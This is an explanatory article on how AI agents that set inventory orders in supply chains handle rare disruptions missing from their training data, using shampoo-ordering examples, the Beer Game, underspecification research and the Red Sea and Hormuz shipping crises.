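# How AI agents that run supply chains cope with rare disruptions outside their training data

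## What do AI agents decide in a supply chain, and what do they learn from?

A supply chain is the line of firms, warehouses and transport links that brings a product from its raw materials to a buyer. Firms must repeatedly decide how much of each product to order, which supplier to order it from, and which route to send it by. They have long used software to forecast sales and suggest quantities. An AI agent takes the current state of the chain as input and makes the decision itself, though sometimes a person must approve it before it is carried out.

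Most of the time, such an agent deals with ordinary variation, such as a slow sales week or a late lorry. Occasionally it faces a disruption, an event that stops or sharply changes supply, transport or demand for longer than ordinary variation does. For example, a port might shut, a sole supplier might go bankrupt, or people across a country might start hoarding one product. But the agent's training data, and the record its owner uses to judge it, come almost entirely from ordinary periods.

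### The weekly order

In the supply chain for a brand of shampoo, for example, a factory fills the bottles and ships them by the pallet to a distributor, the distributor supplies a wholesaler, and the wholesaler supplies a chain of shops. Every Monday the shops' buyer decides how many bottles to order. To decide, the buyer needs to know how many bottles are on the shelves, how many customers have ordered but not yet received (unfilled orders, or backorders), how many are already on the way from the wholesaler (pipeline stock), and the lead time, which is the wait between placing an order and receiving the goods. The lead time makes the decision hard because the buyer has to order for demand that nobody has seen yet. If it is two weeks, Monday's order arrives too late for this week's customers and next week's.

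Errors in either direction cost money. Spare bottles tie up cash and space, and missing bottles lose sales. Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *DeepStock*, write the standard form of this trade-off, which charges an amount h for each unit left over at the end of a day and an amount b for each unit of demand that the stock could not meet:

cost of a day = h × (units left over) + b × (units short)

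In the paper's synthetic experiments, b is 0.9 and h is 0.1, so a missing unit costs nine times as much as a spare one, and a good policy deliberately keeps spare stock. Real firms have trouble estimating b because an empty shelf produces no sales record, and nobody can count the customers who left without buying. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company whose ordering system the paper describes, therefore scores its policies by the share of days that end with a product out of stock and the average time a unit sits in the warehouse, both of which it can observe.

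A classic answer to the Monday question is the order-up-to rule, which textbooks also call a base-stock policy. The buyer fixes a target and each week orders the gap between the target and the stock position:

order = target − stock position

stock position = stock on hand + pipeline stock − unfilled orders

Suppose the shops sell 100 bottles a week and the lead time is two weeks. Today's order has to last until next Monday's order arrives, three weeks from now. The target is therefore 360 bottles: 300 for three weeks of sales and a reserve of, say, 60 for busy weeks. If 160 bottles are on the shelves, 100 are on the road and no customer is waiting, the stock position is 260 and the buyer orders 100. A buyer who forgot the bottles on the road would order 200.

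The target assumes a lead time of two weeks. If the lead time grows to five weeks and the target stays at 360, those 360 bottles have to cover six weeks of sales. Once the chain settles, the buyer still orders 100 bottles a week, as the rule requires, but every week ends with customers waiting for 240 bottles, assuming they are willing to wait.

An ordering policy is any method that uses current stock and orders to decide the next order, whether a person wrote it or a computer learned it.

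### Two kinds of agent

A trained ordering policy is usually a neural network, a large formula with adjustable settings that takes in stock figures and facts such as the season and coming promotions, and outputs an order quantity. The main training method is reinforcement learning. The network starts with more or less arbitrary settings and places orders in a simulated business. The simulator subtracts sales, delivers goods after the lead time and adds up the costs. The training program then adjusts the settings in a direction that should lower the total cost, and repeats the process many thousands of times.

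The simulator can draw demand from an invented probability distribution or replay real sales day by day. Replay works because a new policy's orders would have had little effect on what customers wanted, so the same sales record can be used to test any number of policies. Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues built a simulator for Amazon this way in *Deep Inventory Management* (2022). In *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025), Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, also at Amazon, train policies across many products using only the historical information that a firm would have had at the time.

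The other way to train an agent is by imitation. Once a quarter is over, its sales are known, so a program can compute which orders would have cost the least. The network then learns to approximate those orders using only the information available at the time. Xie and colleagues describe a system that JD.com, another large Chinese online retailer, built around orders computed in hindsight like this.

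The events a trained policy has learned from depend on the period its training data covers. Alibaba aims to retrain about every month and a half on the most recent 90 days of data. One of its internal tests used 55,000 product histories, which is a lot for learning how differently products sell, but they all cover the same three months, July to September 2024. If a type of disruption strikes once in ten years, the chance that a given 90-day window includes the start of one is about one in 40, and adding products does not change that.

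Replay also leaves out things that did happen. Alibaba's simulator gives each product a fixed lead time, typically five or seven days, so the agent never trains on a delivery that is three weeks late, even if the warehouse had several that quarter. Demand during a stockout is missing too. Alibaba estimates it by extrapolating from the time at which the stock ran out, which seems reasonable when a product is out of stock for an afternoon, but after a month there would be very little to extrapolate from.

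A language-model agent is built on a large language model, which learns from a vast collection of general text rather than from a particular supply chain. A firm then adapts the model to the job. The simplest way is to write a prompt that describes the agent's role, the stock, the backlog and the shipments on the way, and asks for a quantity. In *Flowr*, a design for supermarket chains, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) also give their agents tools, connecting them to inventory databases, supplier catalogues and purchasing systems. They train open models further on sales records, order histories and logs of dealings with suppliers. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) use both a prompt alone and further training by reinforcement learning, in which the model is scored on the costs of a simulated supply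 chain.

Unlike a 90-day sales record, general text contains disruptions, probably a great many, in news reports of blocked canals, company filings and textbook cases. This gives some reason to hope that a language model can use a message saying that a port has closed, for which a trained ordering policy may have no input. But text mostly preserves what people said about a disruption, and seldom the weekly stock, orders and costs that would show which orders were right. Further training on a firm's own records does not supply these figures either, unless the firm has been through a similar disruption and kept the data.

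### The Beer Game and the bullwhip effect

In a real supply chain, suppliers make decisions as well as buyers. The best-known way to study how these decisions affect each other is the Beer Game, a classroom simulation from the 1960s. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory in a single line. Each week, the factory player decides how much to brew, and the others decide how much to order from the next player up the line. Players may not talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

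Goods usually take two weeks to travel one step, and the textbook instructions on O'Reilly's site allow three weeks for factory production. Each player pays every week for the stock it holds and for its backlog of unfilled orders, and the team tries to minimize the whole chain's total cost. Long and colleagues note that many human players fail to account for pipeline stock, the same mistake that doubled the shampoo order from 100 to 200.

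In the usual script, customer demand changes only once. According to *Beer Game*, an unsigned set of course notes, customers buy 4 cases a week for the first four weeks and 8 cases a week after that, and the factory's orders typically peak between 20 and 40. The notes are a weak source for the exact range, but a long research literature supports the pattern, known as the bullwhip effect, in which swings in orders grow as they pass from the retailer up to the factory.

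It can happen even when no one forgets anything. In the shampoo example, everyone now follows the order-up-to rule without error, using last week's orders as the forecast for the coming weeks. For simplicity, orders travel up the chain instantly.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers buy | 110 | 110 |
| Retailer orders | 140 | 110 |
| Wholesaler orders | 260 | 20 |
| Distributor orders | 740 | 0 |

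Sales rise in week 1 from 100 bottles to 110. The retailer must replace the 110 it sold and raise its stock target by three weeks' worth of the increase, or 30 bottles, so it orders 140. The wholesaler sees demand rise by 40, adds three times that, or 120, to its own target, and orders 260. The distributor does the same arithmetic and orders 740 from the factory. In week 2 customers buy 110 again, so the retailer orders only 110. The wholesaler reads the drop from 140 to 110 as a fall in demand and cuts its order to 20. Real forecasts smooth the figures more, so real swings are smaller. Researchers have also traced the effect to other causes, including ordering in large batches, price promotions, and customers who inflate their orders when they expect a supplier to ration.

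The orders that reach an agent in the middle of a chain depend partly on other people's policies, so a record of those orders reflects how those people behaved at the time as well as what shoppers wanted. The game has become a standard test for AI agents, and Long and colleagues had a language model play each of the four roles.

### What is in use, and who approves the order

Trained ordering policies already run at scale. Amazon's trial in *Deep Inventory Management* covered 10,000 products for 26 weeks. The company held about 12% less stock of the products under the learned policy, with no statistically significant change in revenue. Since October 2025, Alibaba's DeepStock has set the orders for every product that the company manages on its shopping site Tmall, covering more than a million product-warehouse pairs. Both papers state the products, the period and the comparison, but the firms'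 own staff helped produce them, so outsiders have to take the figures partly on trust.

The documented language-model agents mostly advise. *Leveraging LLM-Based Agents for Intelligent Supply Chain Planning* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent at JD.com that splits an operator's request into tasks, uses or creates the tools it needs, and returns a planning report. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (2025) covers models that assist and make recommendations in the supply chain of Microsoft's cloud business. In the Flowr design's proof of concept with a large supermarket chain, a person must approve every supplier order before it goes out.

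There is much less evidence beyond these examples. Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants' jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) reports that Walmart uses a negotiating agent from Pactum to extend payment terms with thousands of suppliers, but its source is Pactum's own website. The same article reports that Guitar Center, an American music retailer, still deals with its vendors through traditional purchase orders and shipping notices. The research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) warned in May of "agent washing", which means relabelling ordinary automation as agents. It judged that most current "agentic" planning tools interpret queries and make recommendations, and that vendors who promise fully autonomous planning before 2027 overstate what is possible.

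Surveys suggest the same, though they should be read with some caution. *Supply chain AI in 2026* (2026), from the planning software vendor RELEX Solutions, reports that 54% of supply chain leaders prefer AI to recommend and people to decide, and that 32% are actively investing in AI and scaling it. It describes a further 10% both as trusting AI with critical decisions that no human reviews and as comfortable with AI making some decisions alone. SupplyChainBrain's *AI Moves Into Core Supply Chain Decisions*, which gives the sample as 514 people in January 2026, describes the 10% as trusting AI with fully independent decisions. These are different questions, and the answers record opinions, not how many orders go out unapproved. A separate Gartner (2026) survey of 140 senior leaders, from November 2025, found that 17% were redesigning their processes around AI at once and 83% were adding it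 step by step.

Gartner (2026) expects spending on supply chain software with agent features to reach $53 billion by 2030. It also predicts that companies will resolve 60% of supply chain disruptions without human intervention by 2031 (Gartner, 2026). Both figures are forecasts, so they aren't evidence of what agents can do today. Alongside the second forecast, Gartner advises companies to limit full automation to low-risk decisions for now.

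Software vendors draw a similar line. An SAP executive told TechTarget that businesses can let AI make many lower-impact decisions "lights out", with no human involvement, but still want a person to approve decisions that involve several companies or affect promises to customers. *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience* (Gieger and Metzger, 2026), co-written by an SAP employee, urges firms to decide before a disruption when an agent may act alone and when it must escalate.

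The same kind of decision can become riskier when conditions change. Gartner includes changes to replenishment parameters among the tasks it recommends automating early, because the cost of error is low. In the shampoo example, such a parameter might be the target of 360 bottles or the lead time used to calculate it. While deliveries take two weeks, a small mistake in the setting wastes a little shelf space or loses a few sales. If deliveries start taking five weeks, the same setting determines whether customers are left waiting for 240 bottles.

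## When does a disruption lie outside the training data?

Conditions are out of distribution for an agent when the process that produced its training data would never, or almost never, produce them. Whether a disruption is unfamiliar therefore depends on the agent's training as well as on the event. For example, a lead time of five weeks is new to an agent trained on lead times of up to two weeks, but routine for one trained on lead times of up to eight.

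### A distribution over histories

That process produces histories. One history of the shampoo business might be a year of weekly sales, deliveries, stock levels and orders, in the sequence in which they happened. Two things generate it: the ordering policy in charge at the time, and the world (or the simulator that stands in for it). The probability of a history is a product over its weeks:

P(history) = product over weeks of π(order | observations so far) × w(sales and deliveries | everything so far, orders included)

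Here π is the chance that the policy places that week's order, and w is the chance that those sales and deliveries follow.

The sequence matters because a run of individually ordinary weeks can be unprecedented. The shops may go a week without a delivery several times a year but never have gone eight such weeks in a row. The definition includes orders because they determine which situations occur. A buyer who never lets stock fall below 50 bottles leaves no record of what happens when stock is almost gone, and a new policy that holds less stock will get near zero without any disruption.

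The definition has to apply to kinds of history, such as all those in which nothing arrives for eight weeks, because any exact sequence of 52 weekly sales figures is extremely improbable, even in an ordinary year. If training draws N histories and a fraction p of them are of some kind, the expected number of that kind is N × p. A simulator that closes the port in one year out of ten will produce about 10,000 closures over 100,000 simulated years. If it closes the port once in a million years, the same amount of training will probably contain no closures. An expected count below one seems a sensible threshold for concern, though "almost never" has no sharp boundary.

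Rare events can therefore lie well inside the training distribution. A storm that delays deliveries for one week a year affects less than 2% of the record, but ten years of data contain ten such storms. Conversely, Alibaba's simulator uses fixed lead times, so even a common one-week delay is out of distribution for a policy trained there.

### Four cases

Suppose the shops have ten years of records and order 100 bottles.

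| Situation | What the record holds | What the order brings |
|---|---|---|
| Rare but represented: the yearly storm | Ten storms | 100 bottles, a week late |
| Beyond the recorded range: a lead time of 12 weeks | Lead times of up to 4 weeks | 100 bottles, after 12 weeks |
| New combination: a storm during a wave of hoarding | Storms and hoarding, never together | 100 bottles, a week late, while customers want 300 a week |
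| Changed effect of orders: the route closes | Every order arrived sooner or later | Nothing |

Only the yearly storm lies inside the training distribution.

With a lead time of 12 weeks, the agent still has an input for the quantity that changed, but the value is outside the range it was trained on. The order-up-to rule sets the target at 13 weeks of sales, or 1,300 bottles, plus a reserve. If sales vary independently from week to week, the reserve grows with the square root of the time covered, from 60 bottles to about 125. The rule follows from how stock and deliveries work, so it holds at 12 weeks as well as at two, provided that demand behaves as before. A trained network has fitted a curve to examples that stop at four weeks, and those examples don't determine the curve's value at 12.

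New combinations are harder to spot because every part of them looks familiar. A retailer might have two suppliers that have each failed occasionally. Each time, the other supplier covered the gap at a slightly higher price, so the record contains only inexpensive failures. If both fail in the same week, nobody covers the gap, and the cost bears little relation to the sum of the two earlier costs. If each supplier fails in one week out of 20, independently of the other, both fail together in one week out of 400, or about once in eight years. A common cause such as an earthquake would make joint failures more frequent, but years of separate failures may not reveal that risk. A record also can't cover every combination, because ten kinds of shock make 45 pairs and 120 triples.

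Shipping has produced combinations like this. An importer on the US east coast can bring goods from Asia through the Panama Canal or the Suez Canal, and each route is normally a substitute for the other. UNCTAD's *Global maritime transport* (2026), a note from the UN's trade and development agency, lists drought in Panama and insecurity around Suez among the overlapping disruptions since 2020, and describes such shocks as "converging and compounding".

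In all these situations, an order still brings goods eventually. When a route closes, the term w itself changes, and the link the agent learned between orders and deliveries no longer exists. The order-up-to rule can then produce odd results. Just after Monday's order, the shops have 160 bottles on the shelves and 200 on the road, for a stock position of 360. The road then closes for ten weeks, while the wholesaler keeps accepting orders and customers are willing to wait. By the end, the shops have 1,200 bottles on order and owe customers 840. The stock position is still 360, exactly on target, and the rule has ordered 100 bottles every week, just as it did before the closure.

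An export ban stops purchases from one country, whatever price the buyer offers. Luo (2026), in *From Topology to Trajectory*, argues that forecasting models built for stable periods fail under export controls because they allow for random drift in the data, whereas export controls set hard limits on what anyone may do. The argument is sensible, but the evidence is thin. It comes from a single-author preprint with tests in a simulated semiconductor supply chain of six companies.

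Rationing changes the effect of orders more gradually. Say a supplier has 600 bottles a week for customers who need 1,000, and fills 60% of every order. A buyer who needs 100 bottles can get them by ordering 167. But if every customer does the same, orders rise to 1,670, the supplier fills 36% of each, and the buyer is back to 60 bottles. The number of bottles a buyer receives now depends on how other buyers react to the shortage, and data from times of plentiful supply does not include those reactions.

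### Suez, the Red Sea and Hormuz

On 23 March 2021 the container ship Ever Given ran aground in the Suez Canal and blocked it for six days. Hardly any firm had a wedged ship in its data, but an ordering agent has to deal with the resulting delay, whatever the cause. A European retailer with goods in the queue mostly experienced a delay of a week or two, on a journey that takes more than a month anyway. Storms and congested ports cause similar delays, so an agent trained on real delivery times had probably seen a few like it.

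The Red Sea diversions lasted far longer. Since late 2023, attacks by Yemen's Houthi rebels have led many shipping lines to avoid the route to Suez. UNCTAD's *Review of Maritime Transport* (2025) reports that ships that used to pass through the Red Sea in days sail for weeks around the Cape of Good Hope. It finds no disruption as sustained since the canal closed in 1967. In early May 2025, the tonnage passing through Suez was still 70% below its 2023 average. The goods do arrive, so for most importers the disruption pushed a familiar variable, delivery time, beyond its recorded range.

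How far a disruption lies outside an agent's training data depends on when that data begins. UNCTAD puts the average of the Shanghai Containerized Freight Index, a common measure of the price of shipping a container, at 2,496 points in 2024, up 149% from 2023. By the middle of that year, spot prices were approaching their pandemic peaks. Prices like these were outside the training data of an agent whose data started in 2023, but not of one whose data included 2021.

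The disruption in the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf, changed the effects of placing an order. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and on 2 March Iran announced it was closing the strait. According to *150 ships targeted, 26 killed in attacks in, around Strait of Hormuz* (News, 2026), the US began a blockade of Iranian ports on 13 April, the two sides signed a framework agreement in June, and fighting resumed in July. By early December, attackers had targeted at least 150 commercial ships.

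Traffic through the Strait of Hormuz fell by 97% within days, from an average of 129 transits a day for 1 to 27 February to about four a day in early March, according to UNCTAD's *Strait of Hormuz Disruptions* (2026). PortWatch, the International Monetary Fund's ship-tracking service, has a lower starting figure because it counts only trading ships. Its daily averages, reported in Econofact's *Has the number of trading ships officially crossing the Strait of Hormuz* (2026), were 103 in the week before the war, three before the ceasefire of 8 April, and 12 in the week from 12 April.

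These counts are probably too low. PortWatch relies on the transponders that ships use to report their positions, and the International Energy Agency's *Middle East Maritime Chokepoints Shipping Monitor* reports that a growing share of tankers crosses with transponders off and that jamming and false positions are widespread. In late November, The National's *Shipping review shows further pain ahead* (2026) gave a range of four to 28 ships a day, depending on the tracker. Khaleej Times' *Is Strait of Hormuz open today?* (2026) cites US naval data that show about 32 US-assisted crossings a day, which is still less than a quarter of the 2025 average of 138 vessels. An agent that predicts arrival dates from ship positions would have lost much of its input data as well as the route.

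Buyers who ordered Gulf gas or fertiliser in March often received nothing. The WTO (2026) reported in June 2026 that traffic of liquefied natural gas carriers through the strait had fallen 99%, and that fertiliser cargoes had stayed close to zero since early March. According to UNCTAD, Sudan had bought 54% of its seaborne fertiliser from the Gulf region in 2024. Other buyers still got some supply, but less than usual. UN News (2026) reports that the combined export volume of 12 energy, fertiliser and industrial products from seven economies that depend on the strait was 54% lower in April than a year before.

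For the shampoo importer, the same war mainly affected prices. Only about 3% of the world's container trade went through Hormuz, but the price of marine fuel in Singapore roughly doubled between 27 February and 9 March. If the conflict also lengthened the importer's route, the event was a new combination as well. The Straits Times' *Global maritime trade set for zero growth in 2026* (2026) reports that the conflict spread to the Red Sea, where many ships again switched to the Cape route. So one event can fall under different cases for different agents, and a firm has to classify it separately for each product and supplier.

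### How often long disruptions occur

The most widely quoted estimate, published by the McKinsey Global Institute in 2020, is that companies can expect a disruption of a month or longer every 3.7 years, averaged across industries. At that rate, about one 90-day training window in 15 would include the start of such a disruption.

The estimate is based on the judgement of dozens of supply chain experts whom the researchers surveyed in the car, aerospace, consumer electronics and pharmaceutical industries (Fortune, 2020). Their answers put disruptions of one to two weeks at every two years, one to two months at every 3.7 years, and two months or more at about every five years. These intervals do not quite match the headline figure if the two longer categories are separate, because a disruption of a month or longer would then come about every 2.1 years. The published wording leaves it unclear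 whether they are separate, and the two readings differ by nearly a factor of two.

The financial figures are based less directly on observation, because McKinsey modeled the losses from estimated frequencies, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Shocks to Supply Chains Can Erase a Year’s Profit, McKinsey Says* (2020). McKinsey's report covers 325 companies in 13 industries. In some industries, a severe shock of 100 days could wipe out a year's earnings.

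For training an agent, the larger difficulty is that the survey sorts disruptions by length. A factory fire, a strike and a closed strait count as the same event if each stops supply for six weeks. A firm that suffers one long disruption every 3.7 years would have about five in 20 years, and perhaps no two alike. The frequency of long disruptions in general is therefore much higher than the frequency of any particular kind, and an agent needs examples of the kind it will face. (How to estimate the rate of a kind that has never occurred is a separate problem.)

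### What a language model has read

A language-model agent's training text describes many disruptions but seldom records the orders placed during them, so an event can be inside the training distribution as a subject but outside it as a situation to act in. A model whose training text ends in January 2026 has very likely been trained on accounts of the 1967 Suez closure and the Ever Given, and on some of the many studies of what a closure of Hormuz would do. This training gives it general knowledge about w, but no practice in choosing orders week by week while w changes.

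So a model might correctly report that the road is closed and still count the 1,200 bottles on order as incoming stock. Luo describes a similar gap, where language models rate a plan highly because it fits the text of a policy, without accounting for the physical state of the stock. For example, switching to a cheaper supplier may comply with every new rule and still create a bottleneck further down the chain.

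The boundary is also hard to locate for an agent built on a large language model. The owner of a trained ordering policy can search its training data for the longest lead time, but developers of large language models seldom publish the text they train on. A firm therefore usually cannot check whether that text described a given event, or how accurately. If the firm trains the model further in a simulated supply chain, as Long and colleagues did, the extra training covers only situations the simulator can produce, whatever the earlier text described.

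### Data that arrive after the event

A disruption is fully recorded only once it is over, and the next one may differ, even in the same place. In June 2025, the United States struck Iranian nuclear sites, and there was intense speculation that the Strait of Hormuz would be closed. The Maritime Executive's *Strait of Hormuz Traffic Returns to Near-Normal* (2025) names six ships that turned around, but the average number of transits held steady except for a small drop on 24 June. UNCTAD likewise found no significant change by the end of that month. An agent trained on this episode, with news of threats among its inputs, could have learned that such threats pass and goods still arrive. Eight months later, the same kind of news preceded a 97% fall in transits.

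Frequent retraining only partly helps. With a 90-day window like Alibaba's, the day Iran announced the closure would have dropped out of the data by the end of May, while the strait was still almost empty. A policy retrained in June could learn from the shortage but would have no example of how it began.

If a disruption lasts long enough, an agent trained during it will treat it as normal. An importer's agent trained only on data from 2024 and 2025 learns lead times based on the voyage around the Cape of Good Hope. A general return to the Suez route would lie outside its training data, because goods would arrive weeks sooner than any in its records and several shipments would reach the warehouse at once.

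## Why can an agent that does well in normal times fail in a disruption?

An agent can sometimes cope with conditions missing from its training data, but its results in ordinary weeks are poor evidence of whether it will. Until a closure begins, a policy that will fail in it can do just as well as one that will cope, and sometimes better.

### Two policies that agree in every normal week

Suppose the shops sell 100 bottles a week and aim for a stock of 300. The wholesaler now delivers each Monday's order before the next Monday. Policy A is the order-up-to rule. Policy B is the same rule, but it mistakenly leaves out undelivered bottles. On a normal Monday the shops have 200 bottles on the shelves and none undelivered, so both policies order 100.

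Then the road closes for six weeks. The wholesaler keeps accepting orders, and customers are willing to wait.

| Week of the closure | Shelf stock minus unfilled orders | Policy A orders | Policy B orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 3 | 0 | 100 | 300 |
| 4 | −100 | 100 | 400 |
| 5 | −200 | 100 | 500 |
| 6 | −300 | 100 | 600 |
| Total | | 600 | 2,100 |

When the road reopens and everything arrives, shops using policy A are back at their usual stock by the next Monday. Shops using policy B have 1,500 bottles too many, which is 15 weeks of demand. Their weekly order to the wholesaler, which had climbed to 600, then drops to zero for 15 weeks. If customers leave instead of waiting, the shops order 300 bottles during the closure under A and 1,500 under B, so B still leaves them with 1,200 too many.

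The two policies are versions of one formula:

order = 300 − (shelf stock − unfilled orders) − w × (undelivered bottles)

In policy A, w is 1, and in policy B it is 0. On a normal Monday there are no undelivered bottles, so every value of w gives the same order. This is true even when sales vary. If customers buy 80 bottles one week and 130 the next, both policies order 80 and then 130. Ten more years of such weeks would not reveal a difference between the policies, but a late delivery would. If one order misses a single Monday, B orders 200 bottles where A orders 100, and the shops carry 100 spare bottles for a week. The cost of holding them would be easy to overlook in a year's average costs.

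A network that learns from this record may have a setting that acts as w. The training program changes a setting only if the change affects the score. Changing this one doesn't, so it stays at its starting value. Some programs also use weight decay, which gradually shrinks settings that don't affect the score. That would push w towards 0, which is policy B.

The fault stays hidden only because deliveries are quick. With a lead time of two weeks, some bottles would always be in transit, and B would order too much from the start. Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, illustrates the difference with two everyday tasks. Someone hammering a nail can keep hitting it until it is flush with the board, because every blow takes effect at once. A restaurant guest who followed the same logic would order another dinner each time the waiter passed, until the first one arrived. A closure puts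 the shampoo buyer in the guest's position, because orders no longer arrive quickly. The players in Sterman's Beer Game experiment made the same mistake as policy B.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on new data from the training conditions. In one of their examples, an epidemic at first grows at a rate of β − 1/D per day, where β is the number of people one case infects per day and D is the number of days a case stays infectious. Early case counts determine this rate, but not β and D separately. Cases grow by 10% a day whether each one infects 1.1 people a day for one day or 0.15 people a day for 20 days, but at the peak 0.4% of the population is infected at once in the first version and 30% in the second.

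The same thing happened with real data. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 versions of a model that predicts eye pressure from a person's genes, using a mostly British sample. The versions were about equally accurate on other people from that population, but their accuracy varied far more on people from outside it. A version's rank in the first test was only weakly related to its rank in the second, with a rank correlation of 0.135, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match.

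These models only make predictions. For trained policies, there is a similar finding from robotics. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares policies that differ in their random seed, the arbitrary number that starts a training run. Some of them learned to turn a peg around by dropping it above its hole and grasping it again, which worked in simulation but was prone to failure on a real robot. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes large differences between training runs as a persistent problem across reinforcement learning. Many of those are differences in measured performance, though, which an ordinary test would catch. (A language model can also give different orders for the same situation from one run to the next.)

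Designers can narrow the range of possible policies by building in what they already know. Maggiar and colleagues use a network constrained to follow results from inventory theory, such as buying less as the stock position rises. Such a requirement would exclude policy B, because the stock position includes undelivered orders. In their example with realistic demand data, the added structure made the policy more robust on data it had not trained on.

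### How optimisation removes spare stock

Results from normal weeks give no reason to prefer A or B. When the choice is how much spare stock to hold, those results are misleading, because the policy that does worse in a closure costs less until a closure happens.

Suppose a lean policy costs 100 in a normal week, while a buffered one, which keeps more stock, costs 110. A closure costs the lean policy 20,000 and the buffered one 4,000. In every record without a closure, the lean policy is 9% cheaper. The long-run average also depends on how often closures come:

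average weekly cost = cost of a normal week + (loss in one closure ÷ weeks between closures)

| One closure every | Lean policy | Buffered policy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 138.5 | 117.7 |
| 31 years (about 1,600 weeks) | 112.5 | 112.5 |
| 100 years | 103.8 | 110.8 |

The buffer saves 16,000 per closure and costs an extra 10 a week, so it pays for itself if closures come more often than about once in 1,600 weeks, or 31 years. If they come once a century, the lean policy is better. A record with no closures is consistent with either rate unless it is very long.

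Training can produce the lean policy without any special preference for risk. In a simulation without closures, a bottle held in reserve for a closure adds to the storage cost every week and never prevents a shortage, so removing it improves the score. At DeepStock's costs of 0.9 for a missing unit and 0.1 for a spare one, the textbook solution for a single day is to hold enough stock to cover demand on 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1), or 90%, of days. Under that rule, a bottle that sells once in 31 years is never worth holding. An agent that chooses suppliers by price can drop a slightly more expensive second supplier for the same reason.

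Firms add to the effect when they compare several policies over the same quiet period and keep the cheapest. Amazon's learned policy held 12% less stock in its trial. That stock may have been waste or partly a buffer, and a trial without a disruption would give the same result in both cases.

Retraining the agent and comparing the results helps less here than with policies A and B. D'Amour and colleagues note that when the training data conflict with what a model will need later, identically trained models should all share the defect. Two training runs might disagree about undelivered orders, and a firm would notice if it compared the orders they place in a simulated closure. But if the training simulator contains no closures, both runs will tend to produce lean policies, so their agreement is not evidence that the buffer is adequate.

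Firms were cutting spare stock long before they had AI agents. Fortune's *The challenge of plumbing the toilet paper pipeline* (2020) observes that Amazon's skill at stocking only as much as its customers needed became a weakness in that year's toilet paper shortage. The Conversation's *Why your local store keeps running out of flour* says modern supply chains are vulnerable even to minor disruptions, and recommends backup suppliers and more inventory. An optimising agent could make the same cuts faster and for every product at once. But no firm can afford a generous buffer of everything. Amazon Science's *The history of Amazon’s forecasting algorithm* says the company carries more than 400 million products and that holding surplus stock of all of them would be cost-prohibitive.

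### Too little practice in rare states

A designer can include closures in the simulator so that training favors keeping a buffer. The agent may still respond badly when a closure happens.

If a six-week closure starts once every 1,600 weeks, closure weeks make up about 0.4% of the simulated time. If a training program adjusts the network after every 64 randomly chosen weeks, about four in five adjustments will be based on no closure weeks at all. The network uses the same settings in all conditions, so adjustments that suit normal weeks also change what it would do in a closure, and the training data includes few closure weeks to correct those changes.

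The size of the loss partly makes up for its rarity. A closure that costs 20,000 over six weeks costs more than 3,000 a week, against 100 in a normal week, so it strongly affects the average whenever it appears. But many training methods deliberately limit such effects. *Contextual reinforcement learning for supply chain management* (Batsis and Samothrakis, 2024) describes one of them, proximal policy optimisation, which limits how far one round of data can move the policy. This limit helps keep a single round from destroying a policy that was working well, but it probably also slows learning from a rare closure.

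Simulating closures more often gives the agent more practice, but it also changes which policy is cheapest. If there is a closure every two years, the supply chain spends almost 6% of weeks in a closure. The lean policy then costs about 292 a week on average and the buffered policy about 148, so training will favour the buffer even though real closures may be too rare to justify it. A designer can correct for this by giving each simulated closure less weight in the score, but choosing the weight requires an estimate of the real closure rate.

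The agent's range of experience can also shrink as it improves. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own data by acting, and Batsis and Samothrakis note that the data from each session may be very narrow. Early in training, a poor policy often runs out of stock, so its data includes many shortages. Once it has learned to keep shelves full, shortages become rare in the data, and later adjustments may undo what it learned about handling them. A network that imitates an expert has a similar problem, because it trains only on the situations that the expert's orders led to. On *gym-invmgmt*, a benchmark for ordering methods, imitation learning did well under steady demand and worse when demand shifted (Barati and Hu, 2026).

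### How an agent's own orders distort its data

Replaying old sales works only if the agent's orders don't affect demand. Maggiar and colleagues assume that orders don't affect "uncensored" demand, which includes what customers wanted but couldn't get. A shop's sales records usually leave out this unmet demand.

Suppose again that the shops have a lead time of two weeks, but now they hold no reserve. They set their target at three weeks of the latest sales, and customers who find an empty shelf leave. During a shortage the shops receive and sell 60 bottles a week, although customers want 100. The recorded demand is 60, so the target falls from 300 to 180. When the wholesaler recovers, it can deliver any amount, but the shops have 60 bottles on the shelves and 60 on the road, so they order only 60 to reach the target. They sell 60 and record a demand of 60 again. The shops go on losing 40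 sales a week, while their sales forecasts look perfect. Besides giving some protection against the shortage, any spare stock would have revealed the error, because sales would have risen above 60.

Empty shelves can also change demand. In the short run, they encourage hoarding. Households with a full cupboard then stop buying, and Kahn (2020) warned in *This is not a drill* of a coming crash in demand that a human analyst would certainly expect but an AI system would not foresee. Over a longer period, disappointed customers may go elsewhere. Barati and Hu simulate this with an index of customer goodwill that influences later demand. In their illustrative settings, the index loses 10% with every period of shortage and regains 1% with every period of good service. At those rates, six weeks of shortage would cut the index to 53% of its starting value, and recovery would take 64 weeks.

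A shortage that makes recorded demand too low in the shops can make it too high at the factory. In the rationing example, buyers who each needed 100 bottles ordered 167, so the supplier's records show weekly orders of 1,670 for a real need of 1,000. A factory agent that treats orders as demand might plan production for 1,670. Meanwhile, the buyers' agents are collecting data in which a large order brings a small delivery. Once supply is plentiful, an order for 167 brings 167, and buyers soon have to cut back.

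It is hard to recognise when one's own orders have caused such swings. Sterman found that most players of the Beer Game blamed outside events for swings their own orders had caused. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) removed the usual operational causes of the bullwhip effect and told every player the distribution of customer demand, but the effect still appeared. An agent that sees only its own sales and deliveries has even less information than those players did.

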